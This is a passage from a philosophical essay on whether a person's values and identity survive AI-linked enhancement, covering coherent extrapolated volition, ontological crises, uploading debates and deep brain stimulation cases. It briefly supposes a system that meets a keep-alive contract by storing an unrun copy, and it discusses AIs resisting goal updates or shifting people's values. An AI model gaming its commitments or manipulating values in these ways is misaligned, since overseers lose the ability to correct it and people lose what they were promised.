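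Finally, Ana could ask whether her loyalty would survive if she knew more. Perhaps she favours her brother partly because she has never met the strangers, and would feel differently if she knew them as well as him. Or perhaps her loyalty comes from the childhood she shared with him, and nothing she learned about anyone else would affect it. To find out, the system would have to decide what counts as knowing more. She could read a file on each stranger, or the implant could make her feel each stranger's fear of dying. The second method would probably weaken her loyalty more, but it is hard to say whether it would do so by informing her or by wearing her down.

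### What people would want if they knew more

The best-known test of this last kind is coherent extrapolated volition. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed it as the goal for a very powerful AI that people could trust to pursue a complicated goal correctly. The test starts from the difference between what people choose and what they want. In an example from LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He picks box A, but you know the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A wouldn't help him, because if he knew what you know, he would ask for box B.

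Yudkowsky's AI would do this for everyone, and for much harder questions. It would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured further together. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, they would know everything the AI knew, consider every argument, understand themselves perfectly and have more self-control. The AI would act only to the extent that most of these imagined people wanted the same thing. For example, nearly all of them might agree that they didn't want to be turned into paperclips but disagree about much else.

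Under this rule, the AI wouldn't favour Ana's brother, because other people would want it to favour their own brothers. But most people, even after learning everything, might want to live in a world where they could put their own families first. In that case the AI would protect Ana's freedom to be loyal to her family, while still not favouring anyone's family itself.

Nobody has to take a treatment, because the AI only predicts what better-informed people would want. Ana could keep every preference she has, but the AI might act on wishes she doesn't recognise. She would have no complaint if, like Fred, she had only been wrong about where the diamond was. This is much harder to accept when learning changes what a person cares about. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know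 whether a large random pattern in a mathematical game would eventually die out. If someone taught the hunter everything the scientist knows, he might lose interest in being chief, but it would be strange to tell him that he had wanted to study the game all along.

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) raises the deeper problem that there are many ways to idealise a person, and they may lead to different values. If the system simulates three ways for Ana to reflect, it may get three different answers about what she values.

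| How Ana reflects | Weight she then gives her brother, with a stranger at 1 |
|---|---|
| Reads and thinks alone for ten years | 800 |
| Spends a month with each of a hundred families | 20 |
| Argues every day with the best defenders of impartial ethics | 1 |

All three Anas know more than she does now, and each might think she had reflected in the best way. The system needs a standard for choosing among them. It could use the standard an idealised Ana would choose, but it would first have to pick a way of idealising her, which is the choice the standard was meant to settle. Averaging the three Anas' preferences would also be a choice, and an Ana idealised in a fourth way might object to it.

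Nobody has run the experiment, and a defender of Yudkowsky's proposal could reply that the real results might be much closer together than these invented numbers. Every reasonable method probably gives the same answer about many practical mistakes, so the choice of method would hardly matter there. All three Anas, for example, would stop paying useless lawyers. But they could differ on how much weight to give her brother, and *An overall schema* predicts that a process of self-correction will have many possible end points.

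Carlsmith used to lean towards the view that people should value whatever idealised versions of themselves would value. He still thinks that people can be wrong about how to get what they want, and that they can treat imagined wiser selves as advisers. But he doesn't think they can leave the decision entirely to those advisers, because they have to choose which ones to trust, and they partly create themselves by choosing. So even if the system showed Ana what each of the three Anas would say about the treatment, she would still have to decide.

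### When a preference loses its object

Some preferences might stop making sense to a better-informed person. Suppose Ana's grandmother wanted above all to save her children's souls, and then became convinced that there are no souls. Her goal would refer to something she no longer believed existed, which is a different problem from learning that souls are harder to save than she had thought.

Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in his 2011 paper *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An ontology is an account of what kinds of things exist, and de Blanc was writing about AIs that define their goals in terms of one model of the world and then replace that model with a better one. The sorting robot in the previous section had a milder problem, because it encountered objects it had no preferences about but could still sort eggs and cubes.

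De Blanc's remedy is to translate. The AI compares the states in its new model with those in its old one, and matches them according to how they behave. Each new state then inherits a score from the old states it resembles:

new score = sum of (strength of match × old score)

The strengths of the matches for each new state add up to one.

Ana's wish to stay alive might need this kind of translation. Her present picture of the world has two relevant states, "Ana is alive", which scores 100, and "Ana is dead", which scores 0. Suppose uploading works, so a surgeon could scan her brain, destroying it, and start a copy on a computer. That outcome scores 100 if it matches "Ana is alive" perfectly, 0 if it matches "Ana is dead" perfectly, and 50 if it matches each equally well. If it scores 50, she should agree to the scan when an illness would otherwise leave her with a 40% chance of living, because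 that chance scores only 40.

De Blanc's method would probably favour the first answer, because it matches things by how they behave, and the copy would go to work, argue about the dam and phone Ana's brother on his birthday. Ana might object that she cared about something that doesn't show in behaviour. Whether the copy would still be her is a separate question, but the system has to assume an answer before it can apply her preference.

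Ana's wish to live is harder to translate when two copies of her are running. If "Ana is alive" becomes "at least one Ana is running", then deleting one of the two copies doesn't lower the translated score. The copy facing deletion would have inherited Ana's fear of death and would probably object. If each running copy counted separately, her wish to live might turn into a wish for as many copies as possible, which she has never wanted. Her old preference fits both translations because she formed it when there was only ever one of her.

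If Ana's contract required a system to keep her alive, the system could store one copy of her on a disk, never run it, and claim it had kept its promise. Before signing, she would need to define what counts as keeping her alive, or specify who would decide later.

### What people say they would keep

Philosophers invented most of these cases, but psychologists have asked ordinary people a simpler version of the question. *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies of whether healthy young people would take drugs to improve their abilities, emotions and social traits. In one study, participants rated how fundamental 19 traits were to a person's identity and said which they would be willing to enhance.

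Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) lists traits by how fundamental participants thought they were. Reflexes came lowest, followed by rote memory and wakefulness. Concentration and musical ability were near the middle, and mood, self-confidence, empathy and kindness were at the top. The more fundamental participants thought a trait was, the less willing they were to take a pill to enhance it. Only 13% would enhance their empathy and 9% their kindness, the two lowest figures for any trait, according to Carter's *Putting a Price on Empathy* (2015). Medical Xpress' *Healthy people and enhancement drugs* (2008) reports that the most common reason for refusing a pill was that it would "fundamentally change who I am".

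These people weren't objecting on moral grounds. Whether they found an enhancement morally acceptable strongly predicted whether they wanted it legal, but not whether they would take it themselves.

The pills would have made people kinder, so refusing them doesn't directly show how hard people would fight to keep the kindness they have. They might have thought they were kind enough already, or that being kinder wouldn't do them much good. Jessie Sun and Goodwin later asked roughly 800 people how they would like to change, without mentioning drugs. *When deciding how to improve our personalities* (Reynolds, 2020) reports that in one of the study's two groups, 48% put becoming less anxious among their top three changes and 44% becoming less depressed. Only 9% listed becoming more compassionate and 3% becoming more moral in general. Friends who knew the participants well had similar priorities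 for them. Sun and Goodwin suspected that people choose the changes that would make their own lives better, and didn't think the results were only due to people already considering themselves good.

Part of the resistance may be to pills. *Public Attitudes Towards Moral Enhancement. Evidence that Means Matter Morally* found that people generally rejected drugs for making someone more moral but were open to programmes that did it without drugs. Many doubted that the drug was safe and effective, although they had read that it was as safe and effective as the alternative. A survey of 1,408 people in Canada and the United States found that people were less comfortable with a pill if it seemed to change the core of the person taking it, but the link was modest. Those who were uncomfortable mostly said that the person in the story didn't need the pill.

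This suggests that people might resist an offer like Ana's. The system is asking her to become more trustworthy, and moral traits are the ones people are least willing to change with a drug. It would also give her a 5% say in what it does as payment. Carter argues that payment could make people angrier, because they tend to react with outrage when someone puts a price on what they consider sacred. They may also wonder what is wrong with a treatment that someone is so eager to pay them to take.

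But the system might be able to change Ana's mind with a slogan. Riis and colleagues found that people became more willing to enhance a fundamental trait, and no longer preferred to enhance less fundamental ones, when an advertisement presented the drug as helping them be who they really were. The trait in that experiment was feeling comfortable with new people. Carter points out that participants considered this much less fundamental than kindness, so the slogan might not work as well for a drug that changed someone's morals. Still, if an advertisement can remove people's reluctance to change part of themselves, their survey answers are a poor guide to what they would keep after a long conversation with a very persuasive AI.

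### What competition would leave

A value could disappear because acting on it took too many resources, even if everyone insisted on keeping it. A commenter under *An overall schema* gives the example of honouring one's ancestors, which Westerners have mostly stopped doing although it doesn't conflict with their other values. It takes time and money, and dead ancestors can't object when people stop.

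Bostrom worried in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that competition could eliminate nearly everything people enjoy. Humour, art, games, dancing and friendship take up resources, and minds that dropped them could work more and multiply faster. If nobody controlled the process, minds that did nothing but work, and perhaps weren't even conscious, might come to dominate. Bostrom considered the objection that such activities had survived competition before. People may have evolved some of them as displays that are hard to fake. Dancing well, for example, shows that a person is healthy and well coordinated. But a mind that could let others inspect it wouldn't need to dance to show its qualities, so making minds readable might remove one reason competition favoured dancing.

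Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* makes a similar argument about competition in general. Millidge tries to answer it in a December 2025 talk, *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, which begins with plankton. There are a great many species of plankton, even though they live in much the same water and compete so fiercely for the same sunlight that they ought to have ended up as one perfect species. A species that spends energy on one ability has less for others. And when one species becomes common, its competitors benefit from evolving ways to beat it, which keeps it from taking over.

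Millidge argues that human values came out of the same kind of competition. A group whose members help one another can defeat people who fight alone. Affection holds such a group together, anger makes its members punish cheats, and curiosity leads them to explore. Cultures then turned these drives into ideas they could teach to children, such as duty and justice. If competition produced such values once, it might produce recognisably similar ones among AIs.

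Millidge sets out conditions for this. The competitors need roughly equal power, so that several can unite against a bully. They must have something to gain from one another, communicate well, and remember who cheated. Cheating has to be possible, since many human values exist to prevent it. The competitors must also lack the computing power to calculate exactly when cheating would benefit them, because people rely on rules like "don't steal" partly to avoid that calculation.

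A version of the prisoner's dilemma shows why it matters that competitors meet again and can retaliate. As before, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and someone who defects against a cooperator gets 5. Suppose that after one defection the other player refuses ever to cooperate again. The defector gains 2 once, then gets 2 less in every later round. If the chance of another round is always d, the expected number of later rounds is d/(1 − d), so defecting is worthwhile only if d is below one half. Two AIs that expected to deal with each other for centuries would do better to cooperate. But if Ana had no way to stop cooperating, because the system could take what it wanted from her, it would get 5 in every round, even if she remembered every betrayal.

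Millidge admits that AIs may not meet the conditions. Some could become much more powerful than others. If they could read one another's minds, cheating might become impossible, and many of the values that prevent it would no longer be needed. If they could merge, there might be no separate parties left to cooperate. These abilities would also let AIs make agreements without humans, and Ana's treatment and value merger would give her weaker versions of them. So the changes that might get her included in an agreement could also remove the conditions under which her values evolved.

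In the discussion under the transcript, one commenter accepts that a society of machines might develop trust, reputation and even something like affection, but sees no reason to think these would extend to humans. The commenter says that companies also have reputations and keep agreements, yet a world containing only companies would be dead. Another commenter points to how humans have treated less powerful animals. A defender of the talk concedes that cooperation among AIs needn't involve humans or match our idea of good.

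A further objection is about what it means for a value to survive. Someone can care about a friend for the friend's own sake or cooperate with them only because it is useful, and the two may look the same from outside for years. But people quickly drop habits that stop being useful, as the commenter who raises this objection did with asking their parents for lifts, and an AI that was friendly only because it was useful would do the same. Competition could preserve everything Ana does for her brother and still remove her love for him. She might not mind if she only wanted him looked after, but she would mind a great deal if she valued the love itself.

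Millidge proposes that people avoid being left out by using much better brain-computer interfaces to take part in the AIs' society directly. Besides being technically difficult, this would put Ana under the same competitive pressure as the AIs. If her loyalty to her brother slowed her down, she would have a reason to give it up that she doesn't have now.

### A world run on old values

Someone who took all these dangers seriously might want to fix human values permanently, but Hibbard fears that outcome. People will go on changing as they become richer and better educated, and he thinks they would regard it as a catastrophe if AI systems still served their old values. Few people today would want the prejudices of past centuries to govern the world.

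Suppose Ana's great-grandmother had signed the same kind of contract as Ana in 1920, giving her wishes a permanent 6% weight. She had seen children die of malaria and wanted every marsh in the region drained. A century later, the disease is gone and her descendants want the marshes back for the birds, but the system still faithfully drains them on her behalf. She might have changed her mind if someone had explained the new situation to her, but the contract covers only what she wanted when she signed.

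Hibbard's solution is to have the AI judge possible futures by the values people hold when it makes its plans, and to have it relearn those values regularly. This is meant to give it no reason to make people easier to please. If it considered drugging everyone into contentment, it would have to judge that future by the values of people who weren't yet drugged, and most of them would hate the idea. The designers build in the updates to the AI's goals because, by the Gandhi argument, it would refuse them if given the choice.

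An AI that planned far ahead might still try to stop people from changing their minds, because it would then act in ways that are worse by today's values. The method also rules out only manipulation that people today would object to. If Ana's system slowly changed her tastes in ways nobody noticed or minded, it would end up serving the new tastes.

One commenter under *An overall schema* suggests that people should decide how they want their values to change, rather than try to work out which values they want to end up with. Ana could do this in her contract by having the system give weight to whatever she wanted at the time, including things she had come to want by learning or growing older, but ignore any change it had caused. This rule would have let her great-grandmother change her mind about the marshes. But after Ana has lived for twenty years in a region the system runs, it will have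 affected most of what she reads, buys and hears from her neighbours, so hardly any change in her values will be free of its influence.

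## Would the person who results still be you?

Suppose Ana signs anyway, and a woman wakes up in the clinic with an implant in her head and some new desires. She has Ana's face and remembers Ana's childhood. If she is Ana, Ana now has a 5% say in what the system does. If she is somebody else, Ana has given up her life and a stranger has that say instead.

When philosophers ask whether the woman who woke up is the same person as Ana, they want to know whether she and the woman who went to sleep are one person or two, not how similar they are. Identical twins can be alike in every respect, but there are still two of them, and one can die while the other lives. The woman who woke up will differ from Ana in some ways, but Ana would also change during a year abroad and still be the same person.

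### What a person might be

John Locke thought in the seventeenth century that memory makes someone the same person over time. Modern theories of psychological continuity add intentions and character, and require overlapping chains of all three to link the earlier person to the later one. Supporters of patternism, a computer-age version of this view, think a person is a pattern of information processing that could run on silicon as well as on neurons. Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, because the pattern can last for years while the water constantly changes.

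Other philosophers think a person is something physical. According to brain-based materialists, Ana is the particular brain and body she is made of. Animalists think she is a living human organism. Sauchelli explains how animalism differs from the psychological approach in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*. If machines kept Ana's body alive after she had permanently lost the ability to think, feel or remember, the organism would still exist, but her mind would be gone. Many people believe that if surgeons moved Ana's brain into another body, she would go with it, which counts against animalism.

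Finally, some philosophers deny that there is any lasting self. David Hume and many Buddhist thinkers held that there are thoughts and experiences, but no separate self that has them.

These accounts differ on whether Ana would still be the same person if she got an implant that stores extra memories, had her neurons gradually replaced with artificial ones, or took a treatment that replaced her love of the river with a love of cheap electricity.

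| Account | Memory implant | Gradual replacement | Change of core values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | She survives if most of her own memories and plans remain | She survives if her mind keeps working as before | It depends on how much changes, and how fast |
| Patternism | Unclear, because the implant alters the pattern | She survives, because the pattern stays the same | Unclear, because the pattern changes |
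| Brain-based materialism | She survives if her brain stays intact | She ceases to exist somewhere along the way | She survives |
| Animalism | She survives | It depends on whether her body is still one living organism | She survives |
| No lasting self | Nobody was there to survive | Nobody was there to survive | Nobody was there to survive |

The accounts of identity on which Ana could safely replace her brain are vague about whether she would survive a change of values, and replacing her brain is risky on the accounts that guarantee she would. Experts disagree about which account is right, so she can't rely on them to settle it. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, cited in *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers 2014), 34% favored a psychological view, 17% a biological view, and 12% the view that identity is a further fact beyond both. In a 2020 follow-up, about 27% considered uploading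 survival and about 54% considered it death.

### Schneider's argument

The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks this disagreement should worry anyone who plans to merge with AI. Schneider (2008), in *Future Minds*, made an argument that she later developed in her book *Artificial You*. It goes roughly like this:

1. You have a self-interested reason to enhance yourself only if you will still exist afterwards.
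2. Leading advocates of merging, such as Kurzweil and Bostrom, rely on patternism to show that they will.
3. Radical enhancement changes the pattern, and patternists have no principled way to tell how much change is too much.
4. A copy could have exactly your pattern without being you, so having the same pattern isn't enough to be the same person.
5. Patternism therefore can't show that you would survive, and for all its advocates know, merging is a form of suicide.

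Schneider supports the third step with a range of cases. A patternist can accept that you would survive nanobots repairing your cells, and that you wouldn't survive losing all your childhood memories. It is much less clear whether you would survive erasing a bad relationship from memory, adding a memory chip to do better in law school, or gaining a bat's ability to navigate by echoes. Anyone who wanted to become superintelligent would have to go through many of these unclear changes.

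She also uses a puzzle from the philosopher Thomas Reid. A schoolmaster flogs a boy for robbing an orchard. The boy becomes an officer who captures an enemy flag and still remembers the flogging. The officer becomes a general who remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. If being the same person depends on memory, the boy is the officer and the officer is the general, but the boy isn't the general. That is impossible, because if A is B and B is C, then A must be C.

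The usual answer to Reid is that the general doesn't have to remember the flogging, because a chain of memories connects him to it through the officer. This solves the puzzle, but it also means that, with a long enough chain, the theory could count Ana as the same person as someone who shares none of her memories or values.

The fourth step is about copying. Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an excerpt from Schneider's book, illustrates it with a novel by Robert Sawyer. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to scan his mind into an android. He expects to wake up in the android's body, but after the scan he is still in his own, as ill as before. The android gets his property, and the original Jake goes to live on the moon. Both remember being Jake, but they can't both be him, because they are two people.

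Now suppose the scan had killed Jake. If the android isn't Jake when he survives the scan, it is hard to see how killing him could make it Jake. Some philosophers accept that it could, because they think you are whichever later being continues you most closely. But then whether the android is Jake depends on whether somebody else, in another room, survives the scan.

Schneider's third step, the blurred boundary, is a weaker objection to patternism than her fourth, the copying problem. Nobody can specify how many hairs a man has to lose before he is bald, but men do go bald, so a blurred boundary doesn't refute patternism. It does leave Ana without any guidance, so a radical change would still be a gamble. The copying problem mostly counts against uploading as a way to survive. Schneider considers adding a requirement that a person follow a continuous path through space and time. Jake would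 then be the man who walked out of the scanner, and nobody could survive by uploading. Ana meets this requirement because a single woman enters and leaves the clinic.

### Replacing the brain a little at a time

Gradual replacement passes it too, but Schneider argues that you might still die. Suppose a doctor replaces 1% of your neurons at each visit with silicon ones that do the same job. After a hundred visits your brain consists entirely of new material, like the copy's, so by her reasoning you are gone. But no single visit could plausibly have made the difference. She concludes that something is deeply wrong with patternism.

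Chalmers draws the opposite conclusion from nearly the same story. Engineers replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that work identically. He is surely still Dave after one month, and each later step looks just as harmless, so he must still be Dave after a hundred. You could deny this by holding that some tiny replacement can kill a person, but then the ordinary death of brain cells might be killing people without anyone noticing. You could also hold that Dave survives to a smaller and smaller degree, which Chalmers admits is possible but sees little reason to believe.

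Both arguments assume that a small step can't kill anyone, so the dispute is mostly about the final brain. Schneider compares it to the copy, but a copy starts in a new place, while Dave's brain kept working in his head throughout. A ship whose crew replaces every plank over the years is plausibly still the same ship, while one built from scratch to the same plan is a different ship. Chalmers thinks such questions are partly a matter of words for ships, but doubts that they are for people. He is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is survival, but would hesitate before letting anyone scan and destroy his brain.

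In *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, the philosopher Weir (2024) objects that surviving the first step doesn't guarantee surviving the last. Weir expects to survive having 1% of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, but not having all of it replaced by Lego. Chalmers can point out that, unlike Lego, silicon circuits would do the brain's job. Weir replies that this matters only if doing the same job is enough to preserve a person, which is what Chalmers was trying to prove.

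Chalmers also expects that most people would come to accept gradual uploading, because friends and relatives who had uploaded would seem unchanged. Weir notes that this is weak evidence that the same person survives, because people would also accept a perfect replica that had secretly taken a friend's place. An unbroken stream of consciousness doesn't prove survival either, since Dave could have the early experiences and someone new could have the later ones.

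In *Artificial Minds and the Dilemma of Personal Identity*, a review of Schneider's book, Coseru (2024) shares her doubts about uploading, but for a different reason. Coseru thinks people are biological processes rather than things. A living body keeps making and repairing itself, whereas a chip depends on factories and power grids. Coseru concludes that replacing, transferring or augmenting working parts of the brain can't enhance anyone. In *Emergent Spacetime, the Megastructure Problem, and the Metaphysics of the Self*, Schneider replies that this resembles patternism, since Coseru also thinks a person's form is more important than the particular matter they are made of. The objection also seems too strong if it covers every implant. Neuralink's device lets Noland Arbaugh do things he couldn't do without it, and he is clearly still the same person.

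Since nobody knows which account is right, Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, recommend devices that supplement healthy brain tissue without replacing it. They warn that even with such devices, a person might not survive a very large change. By this standard, an implant that carried messages between Ana and the system would be fairly safe, but a plan to move her thinking to the cloud over five years would not.

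### Would the new parts be conscious?

Gradual replacement carries a separate risk. Even if the resulting brain did everything Ana's did, it might have no experiences. Nobody knows why brain activity comes with experience, or whether silicon could produce it. If silicon can't, Ana might gradually lose her inner life while her body went on talking about the river.

Chalmers argues that consciousness is unlikely to disappear during the process. If it did, it would have to go either suddenly or gradually. It is hard to believe that replacing one neuron could switch it off. But if it faded, there would be a stage at which Dave saw the world in black and white, for example, while sincerely insisting that the colours were as bright as ever. His circuits would produce the same behaviour as his old neurons, so he couldn't notice the loss. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that Dave stays fully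 conscious.

Schneider would rather test whether chips can support consciousness. When doctors use a chip to replace damaged tissue in a part of the brain that supports consciousness, they could ask the patient whether anything in their experience is missing. If patients kept reporting gaps, that kind of chip would be suspect. But the test is much better at identifying bad chips than at confirming good ones, because a chip that perfectly copied the old neurons' signals would make the patient report that nothing was missing, whether or not that was true.

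The philosopher Nicholas Agar treats the remaining doubt as a bet, which he calls Searle's wager after John Searle, who denied that running a program could be enough to produce a mind. Suppose Ana gives a long, healthy biological life a score of 80, life as a conscious upload 100, and an upload without experiences 0. She should upload only if she is more than 80% sure that the upload would be conscious. Agar expects medicine to offer a good alternative by the time anyone can upload. But if Ana were about to die, and her biological life were therefore worth only 1, a 2% chance that the upload would be conscious would be enough. Schneider told Horgan, in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, that she might take a chance on brain chips herself if she had a month to live.

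### Parfit's reply

Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) is probably the most influential modern book on the subject, thought people worry too much about whether they will survive. Someone might ask whether England was still the same country after the Norman conquest of 1066. Once they know what happened to its people, laws and language, they have nothing more to find out and can only decide how to use the word "same". Parfit thought this was also true of questions about whether someone is the same person. If half of Ana's brain were replaced, there might be no further fact about whether the resulting woman was her.

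Weir explains Parfit's next step with an example of two uploads. Suppose psychological continuity makes someone the same person, and a technician transfers Ana's mind to a computer. Ana survives. If the technician also transfers her mind to a second computer, both uploads have an equal claim to be Ana. They can't both be her, since they aren't each other, so Ana no longer exists, even though the first upload is exactly as it would have been without the second. Yet it would be absurd for Ana to dread the second upload as if it were death. Parfit asked, "how can a double success be a failure?" He concluded that what matters is the psychological connection to some future person, not whether that person is you.

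Bostrom replied similarly to worries about enhancement. He wrote that people can value things other than themselves, and might be satisfied if parts of them flourished in someone who no longer counted as the same person. Philosophers who reject a lasting self can also favour enhancement, for example because they want more intelligence in the universe.

Weir thinks advocates of merging can't use this reply without giving up their best selling point. Advocates promise people that they will personally escape death and enjoy a wonderful future, which appeals to the ordinary idea that survival matters enormously. But to show that an upload would be you, they say that you are only a pattern. If Parfit is right, the survival of a pattern matters much less than people ordinarily think their own survival does. Similarly, someone who prized amethyst because they thought it magically prevented drunkenness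 would reasonably prize it less after learning that it was only purple quartz.

Other philosophers have resisted this. Ernest Sosa compares us to someone who loves cubes and learns that a cube is just a solid with six square faces. That person should come to value such solids rather than stop valuing cubes. Likewise, people who learn that survival is a kind of continuity might still care about it as much as before.

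Ana is in a better position than the people Weir criticises, because she isn't mainly trying to live longer. She wants someone to have a say in what the system does and to use that say on the river's behalf. A successor who shared her goals could do that whether or not the successor counted as Ana. Parfit's reply therefore suits junior partnership unusually well, as long as the successor keeps the original person's goals.

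### When the values are replaced

Suppose Ana has to choose between two treatments. One erases her memories from before she was twenty but leaves her love of the river intact. The other preserves every memory but makes her want the dam. A person has far more memories than final goals, so if we only counted psychological connections, the second treatment would look much more like survival. But it would be a disaster for what Ana is trying to achieve, because the woman who woke up would know which lawyers were fighting the dam and could use the 5% against them.

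So Parfit's reply doesn't help Ana much when her values change. It lets her stop asking whether the woman would be her, but she still has to ask how closely they would be connected. She also has good reason to give extra weight to the values the treatment would remove. Parfit thought it was reasonable to care less about a future self when the connections were weaker.

Parfit described a similar case. A young socialist nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia expects to inherit large estates and plans to give the land to the peasants. He fears becoming more conservative with age, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he begs her. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as gone and of the older man as someone else.

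If the older man asks her to revoke the document, it isn't clear that she may release herself from her promise. The young man who could have released her seems to be gone, although the older man has his name, body and memories. Ana could make a similar arrangement by asking her brother to hold the system to what she wants now, but after treatment she might regard this as interference by a dead woman.

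Ana probably wouldn't treat the woman as a complete stranger, though. In 1970 the philosopher Bernard Williams asked readers to imagine being told that someone will torture them tomorrow, but will first wipe their memories and change their character. Most people would still be terrified. If Ana would fear the treated woman's pain as her own, a person's concern for her own future doesn't depend only on shared values. Ana could care about the woman's suffering as her own and still oppose the woman's plans because their values differ.

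A series of small changes makes this harder. Chalmers thinks a person would survive having their mind rebuilt one component at a time, provided there is reasonable psychological continuity at each stage. The ten small treatments that would end Ana's loyalty to her brother pass this test, because Ana after each treatment is closely connected to Ana before it. A longer series could replace nearly everything she wants, and by the same test the woman at the end would still be Ana.

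Similarly, in ordinary life, a woman of eighty may share few of the values she had at ten, and people don't mourn the child as if she had died. But the woman usually changed because of what she learned and lived through, and she can tell a story that connects her old values to her new ones. Philosophers who hold a narrative view of identity, such as Marya Schechtman, think such a story is part of what makes someone the same person over time. Ana could say that she learned to hate breaking confidences so that she could protect the river, and this story would make sense to her before and after the change. She would find it much harder to explain why she had herself altered to want the dam. Turner and Schneider worry that devices which record and arrange people's memories might also start composing their life stories for them. Ana's system could supply a flattering explanation of why she had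 changed, and her sense of being the same person would then depend partly on the system.

In *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), Agar argues that a change that takes people far beyond human abilities can cut them off from what they now value. This is his main objection to radical enhancement, and it applies even if the person survives the change. Ana loves walking by the river and arguing with her brother about how to save it. A mind that could grasp the river's whole ecology in a second might find both activities as dull as she would find counting to ten. It could have excellent new pleasures, but they wouldn't help someone who wanted more of the old ones.

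Few adults regret outgrowing their toys, but children grow up among adults who can show them what they will get in return, and nobody can do that for Ana. Agar accepts moderate enhancement, and his objection applies more strongly to Kurzweil's extra neocortex than to a treatment that only makes Ana better at keeping secrets.

### Where people think identity lies

Strohminger and Nichols (2014) ran five experiments asking ordinary people which changes would make someone a different person, using imaginary cases such as a brain transplant and a pill that changes one part of the mind. Participants consistently considered moral traits the most essential part of a person. Memories came next, especially emotional and personal ones, and basic perception came far behind. FORRT's *The essential moral self* lists a successful 2025 replication, which also compared morality with ideology and religion.

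The following year, Strohminger and Nichols studied real changes. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory*, they recruited 248 people who had a relative with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or ALS. Frontotemporal dementia often damages moral behaviour and can make people dishonest or unfeeling. Alzheimer's mainly affects memory, at least at first. ALS mostly affects movement, so it served as a comparison.

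The relatives answered questions about the patient's symptoms and how much the patient still seemed like the same person. Those with frontotemporal dementia seemed to have changed most. Across the three diseases, moral change was the strongest predictor of whether a patient seemed like someone else, and memory loss had no measurable effect once the researchers took the other symptoms into account. Relationships also suffered more when the patient no longer seemed the same. A separate study of spouses found no correlation between memory problems and how continuous the relationship felt (*Are spousal carers' perceptions of continuity and discontinuity within the relationship influenced by the symptoms of dementia?*).

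These results are awkward for Locke, and for anyone who expects Ana's family to be satisfied with a backup of her memories. They don't refute him, because people can be wrong about identity, and "she's not the same person" often just means that she has changed a lot. *The moral self and moral duties* tried to separate the two meanings by asking what people would owe to a patient after various changes. It argues that similarity can't explain all the answers, but it couldn't completely separate similarity from identity.

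The diseases also made people worse, whereas Ana's treatment is supposed to make her more trustworthy. In 2015 the philosopher Kevin Tobia gave people different versions of the story of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman whose character reportedly changed after an iron rod went through his head. People were less likely to think Gage was still the same man when he became cruel than when he became kind. Ana's brother might therefore still recognise her if the treatment made her more honest, but not if it made her indifferent to him. It is doubtful that his judgment would show whether she is still Ana, since it may only reflect which changes he would welcome.

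### People who already have implants

Brain implants have changed what some people want. In deep brain stimulation, electrodes deep inside the brain deliver steady electrical pulses. Doctors have used it to treat well over 100,000 people, mostly for the tremors and stiffness of Parkinson's disease and much less often for psychiatric illnesses.

In 2014 Mariska Mantione and colleagues described a 59-year-old Dutch man, Mr. B., who had lived with obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. He had never cared much about music and mostly listened to the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and Dutch songs. About six months after he began deep brain stimulation, he heard Johnny Cash on the radio and was deeply moved. From then on he listened almost exclusively to Cash. When the stimulator's battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites. He also felt so much more confident with the treatment that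 he began to call himself "Mr. B. II".

He was presumably joking that there were two of him. If a new taste in music were enough to make a new person, he would have become a different person whenever someone recharged or changed the battery. According to Heiphetz (2018), people generally consider preferences less central to identity than moral traits. Still, the case shows that electrical stimulation can change something a person enjoys for its own sake, without anyone planning it.

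Other patients have found the effects more troubling. In 2006 a Paris team led by Michael Schüpbach reported on interviews with 29 people with Parkinson's whose movement had improved after the surgery, 19 of whom described feeling strange or unfamiliar to themselves. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues later interviewed 17 patients in Australia. Some felt estranged from who they had been, while others felt the device had restored a self they had lost to the disease. When Sanneke de Haan and colleagues interviewed 18 people treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder, several also said they had become more themselves.

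Nobody knows how common such changes are. In one German study of 27 patients, about a fifth of the patients noticed a change in their own personality after a year, while about two fifths of the caregivers noticed a change in the patient's. In 2018 Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen reviewed more than 1,500 articles and concluded that ethicists had inflated a "bubble" of papers about how stimulation changes personality and identity. Few of these papers presented evidence of their own, and they often cited the same handful of cases. The changes may still be common, since few researchers had looked for them properly.

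The cause is also uncertain. Parkinson's can make people apathetic, and some drugs for it can make them gamble compulsively. Doctors often reduce those drugs after the surgery, so a patient who feels different may be reacting to the stimulation, the disease, the lower dose, or suddenly being able to walk again. The patient whose taste in music came and went with the battery is better evidence of a direct effect, but he is only one person.

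The case closest to Ana's involved a device that only read the brain. Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, was one of 15 people in a trial of an implant that warned them when a seizure was likely. The warnings gave her time to take medication or get somewhere safe. She came to feel that she and the device had become one, and that she was more herself with it than she had ever been. About two years later, the company ran out of money and she had to have it removed. She grieved for it for years, and said she had lost a part of herself.

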